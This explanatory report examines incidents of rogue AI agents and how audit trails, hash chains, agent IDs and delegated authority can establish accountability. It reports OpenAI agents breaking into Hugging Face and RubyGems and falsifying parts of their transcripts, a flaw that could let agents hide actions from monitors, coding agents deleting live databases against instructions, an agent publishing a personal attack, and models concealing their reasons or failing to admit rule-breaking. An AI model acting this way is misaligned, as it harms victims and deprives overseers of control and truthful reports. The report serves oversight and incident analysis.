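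The bigger limitation is the investigation's scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its task did not include confirming the report's claims. METR and Redwood therefore studied what the agents did, while the account of what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI.

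METR discloses other constraints on its investigation. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

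METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions. It stands by its findings, and the admission doesn't discredit them, but any investigator will feel this pressure when the company under investigation decides whether to invite them back.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter thought lawmakers should consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies would not agree to it. METR has since asked for deeper access too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*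 reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, which would include the period that OpenAI had excluded.

A later review gives another reason for independent checks. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

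### RubyGems and the incidents that OpenAI had not reported

OpenAI's agents had carried out at least one attack before the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders traced it. RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing code in the Ruby programming language, received more than 2,000 malicious packages on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days to stop the attack.

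Four months later, the non-profit Nightingale Collective attributed the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, its evidence included hundreds of packages with "oai" in their name or author field. This would be weak evidence alone, since anyone can type those letters. But the agents had also retrieved 49 of the same files, using the same methods, as agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki in May. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki incident the most convincing part of the case.

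OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had reached the internet through RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* describes these tasks as filling in spreadsheets and writing reports. The confirmation establishes whose agents they were, but not whether they also tried to steal the keys that let RubyGems users publish code, a more serious allegation that OpenAI's statement to reporters did not mention. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had obtained keys this way, though Nightingale Collective could not rule it out.

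Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. Willison sees two bad explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and chose not to tell the victim.

The first is at least plausible given the amount of data. By October, OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe case. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who has since sued the company, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

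The RubyGems case is less encouraging than the Hugging Face one. Detailed logs are of little use to a victim if nobody searches them for the right event, and at RubyGems volunteers had to compare public traces to identify the agents. They succeeded partly because the agents had made little effort to hide. An agent that left fewer public traces could have gone unidentified until OpenAI found it in its own search.

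### Agents in ordinary use

All these agents were in training or internal testing. The ones that attacked Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. In an experiment after the breach, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The breach is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will do something similar.

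Documented failures in ordinary use are usually more mundane. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, as ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* recounts. It caused a 30-hour outage, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

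PocketOS knew immediately which agent was to blame, but several companies had contributed to the loss. The agent was a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway held the data, and its system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put part of the blame on Railway, which recovered the data and now gives customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion.

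Crane also published what he called the agent's confession to guessing that the command would affect only a test environment. A model generated that text after the event, in answer to a question, so it is much weaker evidence than a log of the commands and permissions.

In another case, the victim could not tell who was behind the agent. In February 2026, a coding agent calling itself "MJ Rathbun" researched Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the software library matplotlib, and published a personal attack on him after a dispute over a code contribution. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, identifies neither the agent's operator nor the model. On that evidence, Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI had logs and contacted Hugging Face within days.

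It is hard to say how common such incidents are because the totals depend heavily on what people count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and separates those that had real consequences for someone from demonstrations that a failure was possible. It counts the Replit deletion as an event with real consequences. Researchers also found that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

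Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that another archive had 354 entries by late September 2026, of which only 127 involved confirmed harm, 70 were policy developments and 85 were pieces of research. Neither total is enough to calculate a failure rate without also knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

The security company Manifold Security used a narrower definition and looked at what companies disclosed. It found 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. OpenAI took under two weeks to disclose the Hugging Face incident, but longer than the median in the RubyGems case. Companies fully explained the root cause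 in only 24% of the incidents and identified the exact model and version in only 12%.

These gaps make it hard for outsiders to work out what went wrong, let alone who is responsible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident reports draw largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

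## How does an audit trail for an AI agent work?

OpenAI could work out what its agents had done to Hugging Face because it had kept detailed logs. An *audit trail* is a more deliberate kind of log that records an agent's inputs, authority, actions and results in time order. It should let people who were not there find out what happened, even if they do not trust the company that kept the record.

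Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to send repeat prescriptions to a pharmacy, where a second agent handles refills. A doctor has approved 30 blood-pressure tablets of 5 mg, one a day. The refill agent orders 10 mg tablets from the pharmacy's dispensing system, and the pharmacy posts them. The patient takes a double dose and ends up in hospital. The clinic and the pharmacy blame each other's agents.

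### What the record has to hold

To settle that argument, the pharmacy's log would need at least the following:

| Content | In the pharmacy's log | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and model version | Refill agent, this particular run, and the model it used | To separate this run from thousands of others and spot a recent update |
| Who authorised the agent | The pharmacy, through a named pharmacist | To find the person or firm behind the agent |
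| Limits of that authority | May refill at the prescribed strength; any change needs a pharmacist | To tell whether the agent broke a rule |
| Inputs | Prescription from the clinic's agent for 30 tablets of 5 mg | To tell whether the mistake came from outside |
| Tool calls with parameters | Order to the dispensing system for 30 tablets of 10 mg | To see exactly what the agent did |
| Results | 30 tablets of 10 mg posted | To see whether the order took effect |
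| Human approvals | None | To tell whether a person had a chance to catch the mistake |
| Time | 14:02 to 14:20 | To put the events in order |

An audit trail needs to record the parameters of each call as well as the call itself. If the log showed only that the refill agent had contacted the dispensing system, an auditor would know that an order went out but not its strength. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in a log and the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each action. A log that includes every relevant action can still be useless if it leaves out those fields.

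The "none" under human approvals also has to be recorded explicitly, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the order or that the software failed to record an approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each stage of a task, and they treat this as an open problem.

One proposal sets five conditions for a sound audit. The auditor must be able to find out what the agent did, see the context in which it acted, check the action against the rules, trace who was responsible, and trust the evidence. The proposal's review of earlier work found that context and trustworthy evidence were the most neglected. Context includes failed attempts, retries and handovers between agents, which ordinary monitoring tools rarely record as separate stages.

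Some of the relevant decisions are made long before the agent runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was live, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many companies these facts are scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

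Their design therefore records human decisions alongside technical events. Each approval, temporary waiver of a normal control, or formal statement that the system meets a requirement gets its own entry, with the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions. At the pharmacy, these entries could show that someone had moved the refill agent to a new model the day before, and who had approved the change. But Nian and colleagues point out that the design follows a model from training to deployment and does not cover the tool calls and retries of an agent at work. The pharmacy would also need a record of those.

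*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for managing the identities of AI systems, adds that every agent should have a named human owner who is accountable in practice as well as on paper. A log can record the owner's name, but an auditor would need interviews and staff records to establish whether that person had the time and authority to control the agent.

### What the software observed and what the model wrote

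A log contains both records made by the software around the model and text written by the model itself. The software that sends the refill agent's order to the dispensing system can save an exact copy of it. If someone later asks the agent why it chose 10 mg, its explanation may sound convincing but have little to do with the cause.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stories that rationalise an outcome after the fact from explanations that an investigator can test. The coding agent's "confession" in the PocketOS case is an after-the-fact story.

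An agent should not be able to write or edit its own log. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. A safer recorder sits between the model and its tools, outside the agent's reach. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which some of them built. Aegis intercepts each tool request from the model, checks it against the company's rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It records every request and decision.

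Audit trails often mix events that software observed with opinions that a model formed. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives a sample log from an email agent that needs a person's approval once it has generated a message. One entry records that the agent generated the email at 08:24:37, which the software observed. Another records a language model's opinion that the condition for asking a person had therefore been met, along with its reason. In this case, an auditor can check that opinion against the timestamp. The log then records the person's reply, which was to change the date of an event to October 31. If the log held only the words "human reviewed", an auditor might mistake that reply for an approval.

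A model's written reasoning is worth keeping. METR relied partly on it to work out the motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the log should label it as the model's own account, so that nobody mistakes it for an observed fact.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Even a complete log is weak evidence if the company that kept it can quietly edit it. Engineers deal with this by using a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function always gives the same fingerprint for the same text and, in practice, a different one if even a comma changes. In a hash chain, each entry stores a fingerprint of its own contents together with the previous entry's fingerprint:

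h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here record(i) is the content of entry i, h(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an entry breaks all the links after it.

A toy hash, simple enough to calculate by hand, works the same way as a real one. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the numbers in the new entry (reading 14:02 as 1402), and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the calculation starts from 0. Its numbers are 1402, 5 and 30, which total 1437, so its hash is 437. The only number in the second entry is a time, so the total is 7 × 437 + 1402 = 4461 and the hash is 461.

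| Entry | Time | Event | Strength | Tablets | Hash | Hash if entry 1 has 10 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Refill agent receives the prescription from the clinic's agent | 5 mg | 30 | 437 | 442 |
| 2 | 14:02 | Refill agent checks its rules; result: no pharmacist needed | – | – | 461 | 496 |
| 3 | 14:03 | Refill agent orders tablets from the dispensing system | 10 mg | 30 | 670 | 915 |
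| 4 | 14:20 | Dispensing system reports the tablets posted | 10 mg | 30 | 150 | 865 |

Suppose someone at the pharmacy changes the strength in entry 1 from 5 mg to 10 mg, so that the clinic's agent appears to have asked for the wrong tablets. An auditor who recalculates the hash for entry 1 gets 442, but the log still has 437. If the forger replaces 437 with 442, the mismatch moves to entry 2, where the calculation gives 496 and the log has 461. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from entry 1 to the end of the log.

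The toy function is too weak for real use because a forger could change the prescription to 25 tablets of 10 mg, and the hash would stay at 437, since the numbers still add up to 1437. Ojewale and colleagues' software and Aegis both use SHA-256, a standard function that computes the hash from every character of an entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

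### Why an outsider has to hold the latest hash

Recalculating a whole chain takes a computer very little time. A forger who controls the pharmacy's entire log can change entry 1, replace all four hashes with the ones in the last column, and leave a chain that passes every internal check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the forger removes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two still form a valid chain, and the log contains no sign that the agent ever ordered anything.

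The pharmacy therefore has to sign the latest hash and send it to an outsider it does not control, such as a timestamping service, an insurer or the clinic. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Say the pharmacy signs the hash 150 and sends it at 14:30, which it can do without showing the outsider the prescription. If someone rewrites the log a week later, the chain ends in 865, which does not match the outsider's copy and so reveals the forgery. Because the pharmacy signed 150, it cannot claim that the outsider made up the number. It also cannot sign a new number and backdate it, because the outsider has a dated copy of the original.

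Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. At Level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At Level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes protect their contents. Level 2 adds a hash chain. Level 3 adds signatures, which they say let outsiders verify the log without relying on the original system. That seems too generous if the pharmacy holds the signing key, because the pharmacy could rewrite the log and sign it again. Even a Level 3 log is weak evidence against whoever keeps it unless an outsider has an earlier hash to check it against.

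Ojewale and colleagues' prototype is a Level 2 log. Its first entry starts from the fixed word "GENESIS", and a checking tool replays the chain and reports the first entry that does not match. Replay alone would miss a complete rewrite or a missing ending, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. They recommend signatures and outside timestamps for stronger versions.

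They also suggest how two companies could connect their logs without sharing everything. The pharmacy could give the clinic a signed pointer to entry 1, containing the log's location, the entry's number, its hash and a few harmless details. The clinic would store the pointer in its own log next to the prescription it sent. If the two later disagreed about the strength, an auditor could compare the entries and check whether either had changed.

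A hash chain protects only the entries covered by a hash the pharmacy has already lodged. If the pharmacy lodges one hash a day, at midnight, a forger can rewrite that afternoon's entries any time before then. The chain also cannot correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

### Tying the action to someone responsible

A trustworthy log that records only that "the refill agent" ordered the tablets may not identify which copy of the agent acted or who is responsible. The pharmacy could be running hundreds of copies, each with different instructions and data, and a court cannot order any of them to pay. The log has to link the action to one run of one agent, and that run to a person or firm.

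*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for *instances* of AI systems, where an instance is roughly one user's continuous session. Each ID consists of a unique code and attached facts, such as the company running the instance, its safety tests and any earlier incidents. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and accident history.

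Existing labels are less precise. A user account distinguishes between customers but not between one customer's sessions. An API token, the key a program uses to access an online service, usually cannot show that the same agent also used another service. An AI system's name in a message proves no more than the letters "oai" did in the RubyGems packages.

IDs could also link an agent to any others it creates. If the clinic's agent started a separate helper for each patient, each helper's ID could point back to the original agent. Some facts could stay hidden from most readers. For instance, only the authorities could see who the user was.

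An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks:

- Someone changes the ID on its way to the recipient. Encrypted connections already prevent this for most online systems.
- Someone invents an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. The company can guard against this by signing its IDs.
- Someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires a technical link between the ID and the agent's actual output.

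Even if all three defences work, the recipient still has to trust the company that issued the ID. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which develops the idea further, notes that a service dealing only with agents could refuse those without IDs. This is harder for a service that ordinary programs also use, because they have no IDs. Attackers could also steal IDs.

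The audit trail also needs to connect the agent to whoever gave it authority. In 2025, South and colleagues argued that agents need *authenticated delegation*, or verifiable proof of who authorised them and what they were authorised to do. They proposed building it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research, the scheme is attractive because organisations could adopt it without replacing their login systems. Under the proposal, software would also turn a permission written in ordinary language into precise access settings that a person could review.

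*AI Identity* (2026) describes an existing method. The agent presents its own credentials and the user's to an authorisation server, which issues a new token that identifies the agent and the user separately. The token shows the receiving service that an agent is acting and for whom. If the agent used the user's password instead, the log would show the user doing everything.

Authority should also narrow each time it is delegated. The doctor authorises the clinic's agent to send a prescription for 30 tablets of 5 mg, and that agent can pass on only the permission to fill the prescription as written. The refill agent gets its general permission to dispense from the pharmacy, so the dispensing system would check both permissions. When the refill agent asks for 10 mg, the system can refuse. If it does not, the log at least shows that the order exceeded the agent's authority.

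*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that current tokens can list everyone in a chain of delegation but do not automatically narrow the authority at each step. They also do not prevent dangerous combinations of permissions. If an agent is allowed to read documents and send email, the token will not stop it from emailing a confidential document to a stranger. The company in the first example leaked its customer's data in roughly this way.

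Several designs from 2026 try to fix the narrowing problem with much the same method as the log. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), the first token in a chain must come from a human user, and each later token contains the hash of the one before it. In *AgentCap* (2026), whoever passes on authority signs each step, and any attempt to widen that authority is invalid. Before an agent acts, the system checks every signature back to the start and checks that nobody in the chain has withdrawn permission.

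This seems to take little storage or computing time. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) reports that each step in a similar chain adds 340 to 380 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, and that checking five steps takes less than a thousandth of a second. The system rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's own tests.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Prakash notes that a scan of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, found that none had authentication. In April 2026, *AI Identity* reported that no widely used token could carry a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically. Payment companies have moved faster, perhaps because of their long experience of fraud. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol for agents ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's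 protocol lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with.

A complete chain would still show only who permitted an action. Nian and colleagues note that South and colleagues' scheme covers only the moment of authorisation, and that tracing who caused an outcome when several agents are involved remains largely unsolved. In the pharmacy case, the chain would show that the doctor had never authorised 10 mg, but not why the agent ordered it.

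### What researchers have measured

Nian and colleagues support their case for auditable agents with three sets of measurements. For the first, they ran a security scanner on the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner found 617 problems and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

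These figures are only indirect evidence about audit trails, because the scan checked for security flaws, not missing log entries. The argument, a reasonable one, is that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. But the scanning tool placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier, so the total is weak evidence.

The second set concerns Aegis and is more useful because it addresses the objection that detailed records would slow agents down. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds while producing signed, hash-chained records, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged about six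 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

That is good evidence that speed is not a serious obstacle, but weaker evidence about security, since 48 prepared attacks are few and a real attacker would adapt. Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of authority behind the call. It could show that the refill agent had ordered 10 mg tablets, but might not trace the order to the doctor's prescription.

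The third set tests what investigators can recover when the logs are missing. The method slightly alters each agent's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents working together, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed every label identifying the agents, its success in attributing text was only 22% to 24%. That is better than other methods, which reached at most about 4%, but far too unreliable to decide who should pay for an injury. The method also works only if someone built the pattern into the agents beforehand, and it cannot show whether an agent followed a rule.

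The researchers developed all three tools themselves and acknowledge in their paper that independent tests would strengthen their case. They did not fully audit any single system, and they studied no commercial products. Ojewale and colleagues built working software that companies can add to existing systems with few changes, but they leave to future research how auditors would use such records and whether keeping them changes behaviour. The technical parts of an audit trail therefore seem practical and cheap, but neither paper shows that a full trail has settled a real dispute.

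### Who has to keep logs

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duties to keep logs, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties fall on both the deployer and the *provider*, which markets the system under its own name. An agent's provider is usually its vendor.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
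| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

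Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that a private employer started using in 2026 to screen job applicants could therefore remain exempt from the logging rules for years, though most vendors probably change their agents too often to rely on this exemption.

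Many agents will never fall under these rules. An agent that emails customers about their orders, for example, is not in a listed area. The pharmacy's refill agent might count as a medical device, depending on what its vendor says it is for, in which case the duties would start in August 2028. Otherwise, the Act would probably not require the pharmacy to log the order.

The provider also largely decides what the logs contain. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires logs that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and that support monitoring once it is in use. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The engineering guide *record keeping* notes that the Act does not specify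 which data other systems must record.

Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or outside copies either. A provider might comply with it by using an ordinary database that its own staff could edit, which is Level 0 on Nian and colleagues' scale. Regulators may close some of this gap through the technical standards. The July amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to order the companies it supervises to preserve data for an investigation, but such an order, like a court's disclosure order, can only cover logs that still exist.

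Voluntary guidance generally recommends more. IMDA's framework extends identity management to agents, so an organisation can track each one and establish who is accountable for it. Google's guidance on secure agents calls for records of inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, the model's intermediate reasoning. It also warns that logs full of private data become a target for attackers and need their own protection. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of their agent's actions, so they can check its work afterwards without having to approve every step.

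These proposals work best if each party does the part it controls. The vendor can build a recorder that captures the right fields and give users a readable view of the records. The deployer can decide which records to keep, protect them from tampering, and set alerts for suspicious entries. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep a single trail for them all. The clinic and the pharmacy have no such coordinator, so they would have to agree in advance on common identifiers and on which of them stores the other's hashes. Neither IMDA's guidance nor the AI Act's logging articles require this.

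## What can an audit trail fail to settle?

Suppose the pharmacy kept a complete log and stored its hashes with an insurer. An investigator can be confident that the refill agent received a prescription for 5 mg tablets and ordered 10 mg tablets. But the investigator can't tell from the log why the agent ordered the wrong strength, and the pharmacy needs to know that before it lets the agent handle another prescription.

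### Why the agent did it

If the log includes the model's written reasoning, that is the obvious place to look for why it acted. Researchers test how far to trust such reasoning by introducing a known cause of the model's behavior and checking whether the reasoning includes it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was only 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation. These figures depend partly on the judge,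 since another way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. This is a problem for deployers because companies with closed models generally do not release the raw reasoning. A pharmacy that uses such a model may have little more than the answer to log.

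Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that asking a model afterwards to explain its output works badly. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in each model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious name, such as Einstein, because it hated humans. The models usually obeyed. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models disclosed the planted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. With milder planted reasons, disclosure rose to between 14.2% and 70.9%.

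Nobody is likely to plant thoughts in a pharmacy's agent, so these rates may not carry over. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem without planting anything. When it asked models about rules they had broken in its tests, they admitted it less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The planted sentences did change the models' answers, which is a good reason to log reasoning as the model writes it. Unlike an explanation given the next day, that reasoning can influence what the agent does.

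Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced a model. One of their tests replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. For some models, tests of this kind rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts as faithful. They are right that an omission does not prove the rest is invented, but the missing item may be the one an investigator needs to explain why the patient ended up in hospital. Gould and Ward (2026) also found, in *Think Fast*, that models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

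A better method is to run the agent again with the same model version, instructions and inputs, change one thing and compare the results. This takes many runs because models vary from one run to the next. If the agent orders 10 mg in 60 of 100 runs when a certain note is in the patient's file, and never when the note is absent, the note is very likely part of the cause.

This only works if the log kept every input and the old model is still available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI models in use, notes that OpenAI gives customers notice before it retires a model. A complaint made two years later may concern a model that nobody outside the developer can run. Some disputes don't depend on the cause, though, since the refill agent broke the pharmacy's rule on changes of strength whatever the reason.

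### What passed between the clinic and the pharmacy

The pharmacy's log in this example is unusually good because it holds the prescription exactly as it arrived. Without that entry, each log would clear the company that kept it, because the clinic's would show that its agent had sent a valid prescription for 5 mg, and the pharmacy's would show that its agent had filled a request from the clinic and passed an internal check.

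Perhaps the 5 mg tablets were out of stock, and the agents agreed on half a 10 mg tablet a day, but the word "half" never reached the label. If neither company recorded the exchange, nobody can tell which side lost the word.

Nian and colleagues expect gaps like this to be routine, because people and software copy agents' output into emails, reports and ticketing systems that strip out details of how an agent produced it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives another reason: developers design logs mostly to help them reproduce and fix failures. Such a log may show that an agent sent a message, but not whose request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it or who could retract it.

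The clinic and the pharmacy could instead keep a shared record of each handoff. It would need much the same fields as the pharmacy's own log, plus the purpose of each action, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording. For the missing exchange, it might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fill a repeat prescription for blood-pressure tablets |
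| Authority | Doctor approved 5 mg a day; neither agent may change the daily dose |
| Message as the clinic's agent sent it | 10 mg tablets acceptable if the patient takes half a tablet a day |
| Message as the refill agent received it | 10 mg tablets acceptable |
| Checks | Pharmacy's software found that no pharmacist was needed |
| Result | Order for 30 tablets of 10 mg |

The two versions of the message show that the fault occurred somewhere between the agents. If the pharmacy's software also returned a signed receipt containing the message it received, the clinic's software could compare that message with the original and raise an alarm before anyone posted the tablets.

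Observer's opinion piece argues that companies' incentives are a bigger obstacle to such records than the engineering, because a record that traces a handoff also assigns blame. This seems right, even for companies that turn out not to be at fault. Before an accident, neither company knows whether the record would help or hurt it, but both know that a patient who cannot show where the mistake happened will have a harder time proving anything against either of them. Each may therefore prefer to keep no record, even though a good one would clear whichever company was innocent.

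According to the piece, the pressure will probably come from customers. Insurers and buyers demanded maintenance records in aviation, and large buyers of AI systems could put similar terms in their contracts before any law requires it. A hospital chain could probably do this, but a small clinic has to take what the vendor offers. Agreeing on a common format will also be slow, since efforts to standardise patient records have gone on for decades.

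The patient is not a party to these contracts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found several systems that kept detailed technical histories but no equivalent record for the person whose work, account or transaction the agent had changed. Sending the patient a readable copy of the handoff would help, and it would also leave a copy with someone who has no reason to get rid of it.

### Private data in the log

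The log fields that help an investigator are also useful to a snooper. The pharmacy's log holds names, illnesses and doses, and perhaps messages that patients wrote in confidence. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. They write that a medical agent capable of a catastrophic error must be auditable, but that the logging this requires may amount to surveillance. Detailed logs can also expose what staff do to developers and auditors who have no need to see it.

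The conflict exists even within a single law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires *data minimisation*, which means using no more personal data than a purpose needs, and limits how long an organisation may keep that data. But it also requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complied, which is hard to do without records.

Redaction is the most familiar remedy, and it is easy to do badly. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated business tasks with deliberate faults, such as software that fetched the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program read a version of the log and proposed a repair, and the researchers reran the task to check whether the repair corrected the output. A simulated attacker used the same log to try to identify the customer from a list of 32.

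With the full log, the program's output was correct in all 210 faulty runs. A common kind of redaction, which replaces anything that looks like an email address or account key with a placeholder, cut this to 140. The program couldn't compare two redacted identifiers, so it couldn't detect that the records belonged to the wrong person. The redaction also failed to protect the customer, because traces of the identity survived elsewhere in the log, for instance as an encoded email address in a notification. The attacker picked out the right customer in 225 of 240 runs.

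Pseudonyms worked much better. If the log shows that customer K made the request and customer M owns the records, the mismatch is obvious without either name. When each pseudonym stayed the same throughout a run, all 210 outputs were right and the attacker's search for names and addresses identified nobody. But an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs. That attack worked equally well on every version of the log in the main comparison. The researchers stopped it by also removing certain counts from a version that reports only whether records match the request. They used invented customers and wrote the pseudonym software for the same identity formats that their attacker searched for, so a real log would probably leak more.

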